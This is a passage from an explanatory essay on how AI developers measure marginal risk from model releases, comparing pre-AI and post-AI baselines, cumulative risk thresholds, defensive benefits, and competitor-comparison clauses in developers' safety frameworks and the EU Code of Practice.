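A developer that allows each model up to two more successful attacks than the previous one would approve all ten releases, and the number of successful attacks would double. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a *post-AI baseline*, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available, from a *pre-AI baseline*, which leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

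*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to judging open-weight releases against earlier open-weight releases, which it calls "a slippery slope". NTIA's third condition makes roughly this comparison, because it counts only the risk that future models add beyond that of weights already public. This made some sense for NTIA, which was deciding whether new restrictions would achieve anything. But the condition would be the same as the rule in the example if it were used to approve one release after another.

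The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a harsher version of the objection, describing marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses with poor security. If one laboratory had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct would be unacceptable even if other laboratories were just as careless.

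In the comments on the post, one participant suggests that, with between three and ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers who are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and it would be 96% if one developer stopped. A developer's marginal risk shrinks as the risk from the others grows, so each of the three could truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Their three figures would add up to less than 10 points.

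Williams and colleagues make a similar point with an example about asbestos. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some countries would hold all of the operators liable.

Rivals' future models further complicate the baseline. Suppose a release would cause three extra attacks a year, but a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway. If only the attacks before the rival's release count, the first release causes just one extra attack. If the rival reasons the same way, each developer uses the other's expected release to excuse its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this could lead every company to behave recklessly, in part because it expects its competitors to.

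### Fixed baselines, running totals and defences

The simplest reply is to use a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in each scenario without any language models, using historical rates and incident reports, and has at least one specialist review each scenario. (To check the reviewing, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert.) *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for attacks such as ransomware against small businesses, then estimates how much the risk would rise if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI.

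With a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example would be part of an increase of ten attacks rather than one extra attack. This method has two drawbacks. It measures the effect of AI in general, so someone still has to work out how much of the increase is due to one set of weights. A world without AI is also getting harder to observe, since a control group that uses an ordinary search engine today will often see an AI-written answer at the top of the page.

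A fixed baseline can also make a ban look more useful than it is. If nine similar models are already public, blocking the tenth prevents at most one attack a year, whatever the total. It seems best to report both the difference from existing models, which is an estimate of what blocking this release would achieve, and the difference from the fixed baseline, which measures how far the overall risk has grown.

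The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must set a stable threshold of tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. If the threshold in the example were a total of five extra attacks a year, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would not. Limiting the total stops the slow increase, but the limit is awkward to apply. The sixth developer may have built a model no more dangerous than the other five, and would be right to call the outcome unfair. No authority keeps a running total across countries either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Because nobody can recall published weights, the five extra attacks would stay in the total unless defences improved.

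Defences can improve, and defenders can use open models too. If better screening of dangerous purchases stopped 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the total after ten releases would fall from 20 to 14, back within the limit. Kapoor and colleagues include such changes in the fifth step of their framework, and they mention language models that help to find software flaws before attackers do. They admit that the framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so a developer who wants to count defensive benefits needs another method.

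The baseline has to be the same for benefits and harms, whatever the method. If attackers gain little from a release because comparable models are already available, defenders also gain little, because they can use those models too. A developer can't fairly measure the harm against today's models and the benefit against a world with no AI. Some benefits still count under the same baseline, such as lower prices or a licence that hospitals can accept, but only if existing models don't already offer them.

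### Developers' frameworks and the EU code

Developers publish safety frameworks to explain when they will add safeguards or hold back a model, and some of these frameworks now include comparisons with existing models. Williams and colleagues found at least six that explicitly or implicitly compared risk with competitors' models. The table is current to October 2025, and some clauses may have changed in the 2026 versions.

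| Developer | Comparison with other models or tools |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer lacks comparable ones, if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk. It would say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. |
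| Google DeepMind | It may adjust the security of a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. |

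OpenAI's clause protects best against a race to the bottom, because a company that has to stay safer than its rival can't just match the rival's safeguards. But two companies with such a clause could still take turns lowering their safeguards in response to a third. Under Meta's test, if two developers released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would count as critical, because the scenario would occur even if either one were withheld.

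All of these clauses require a company to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably. This is much easier with an open-weight rival, because anyone can download the weights and test them. Open weights with weak safeguards also have a more lasting effect on the baseline, because they remain available for good. A company that runs a hosted service can repair weak safeguards, and its competitors would then lose their excuse.

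Outside reviewers have begun to mark companies down for these comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because its framework allows small increases in risk relative to competitors to justify deployment. No company in the review scored above 25% for defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a definition, small increases in risk can add up with no fixed limit on the total.

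According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, appears to let companies use open models as a baseline for security risks, which its Commitment 6 covers. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks, such as harmful answers. A security baseline makes sense because there is little point in guarding a model's weights from thieves if a better model is free to download. But it is of little use to a developer that intends to publish its weights anyway. That developer would need to know whether it may also use other open models as a baseline for safety risks.
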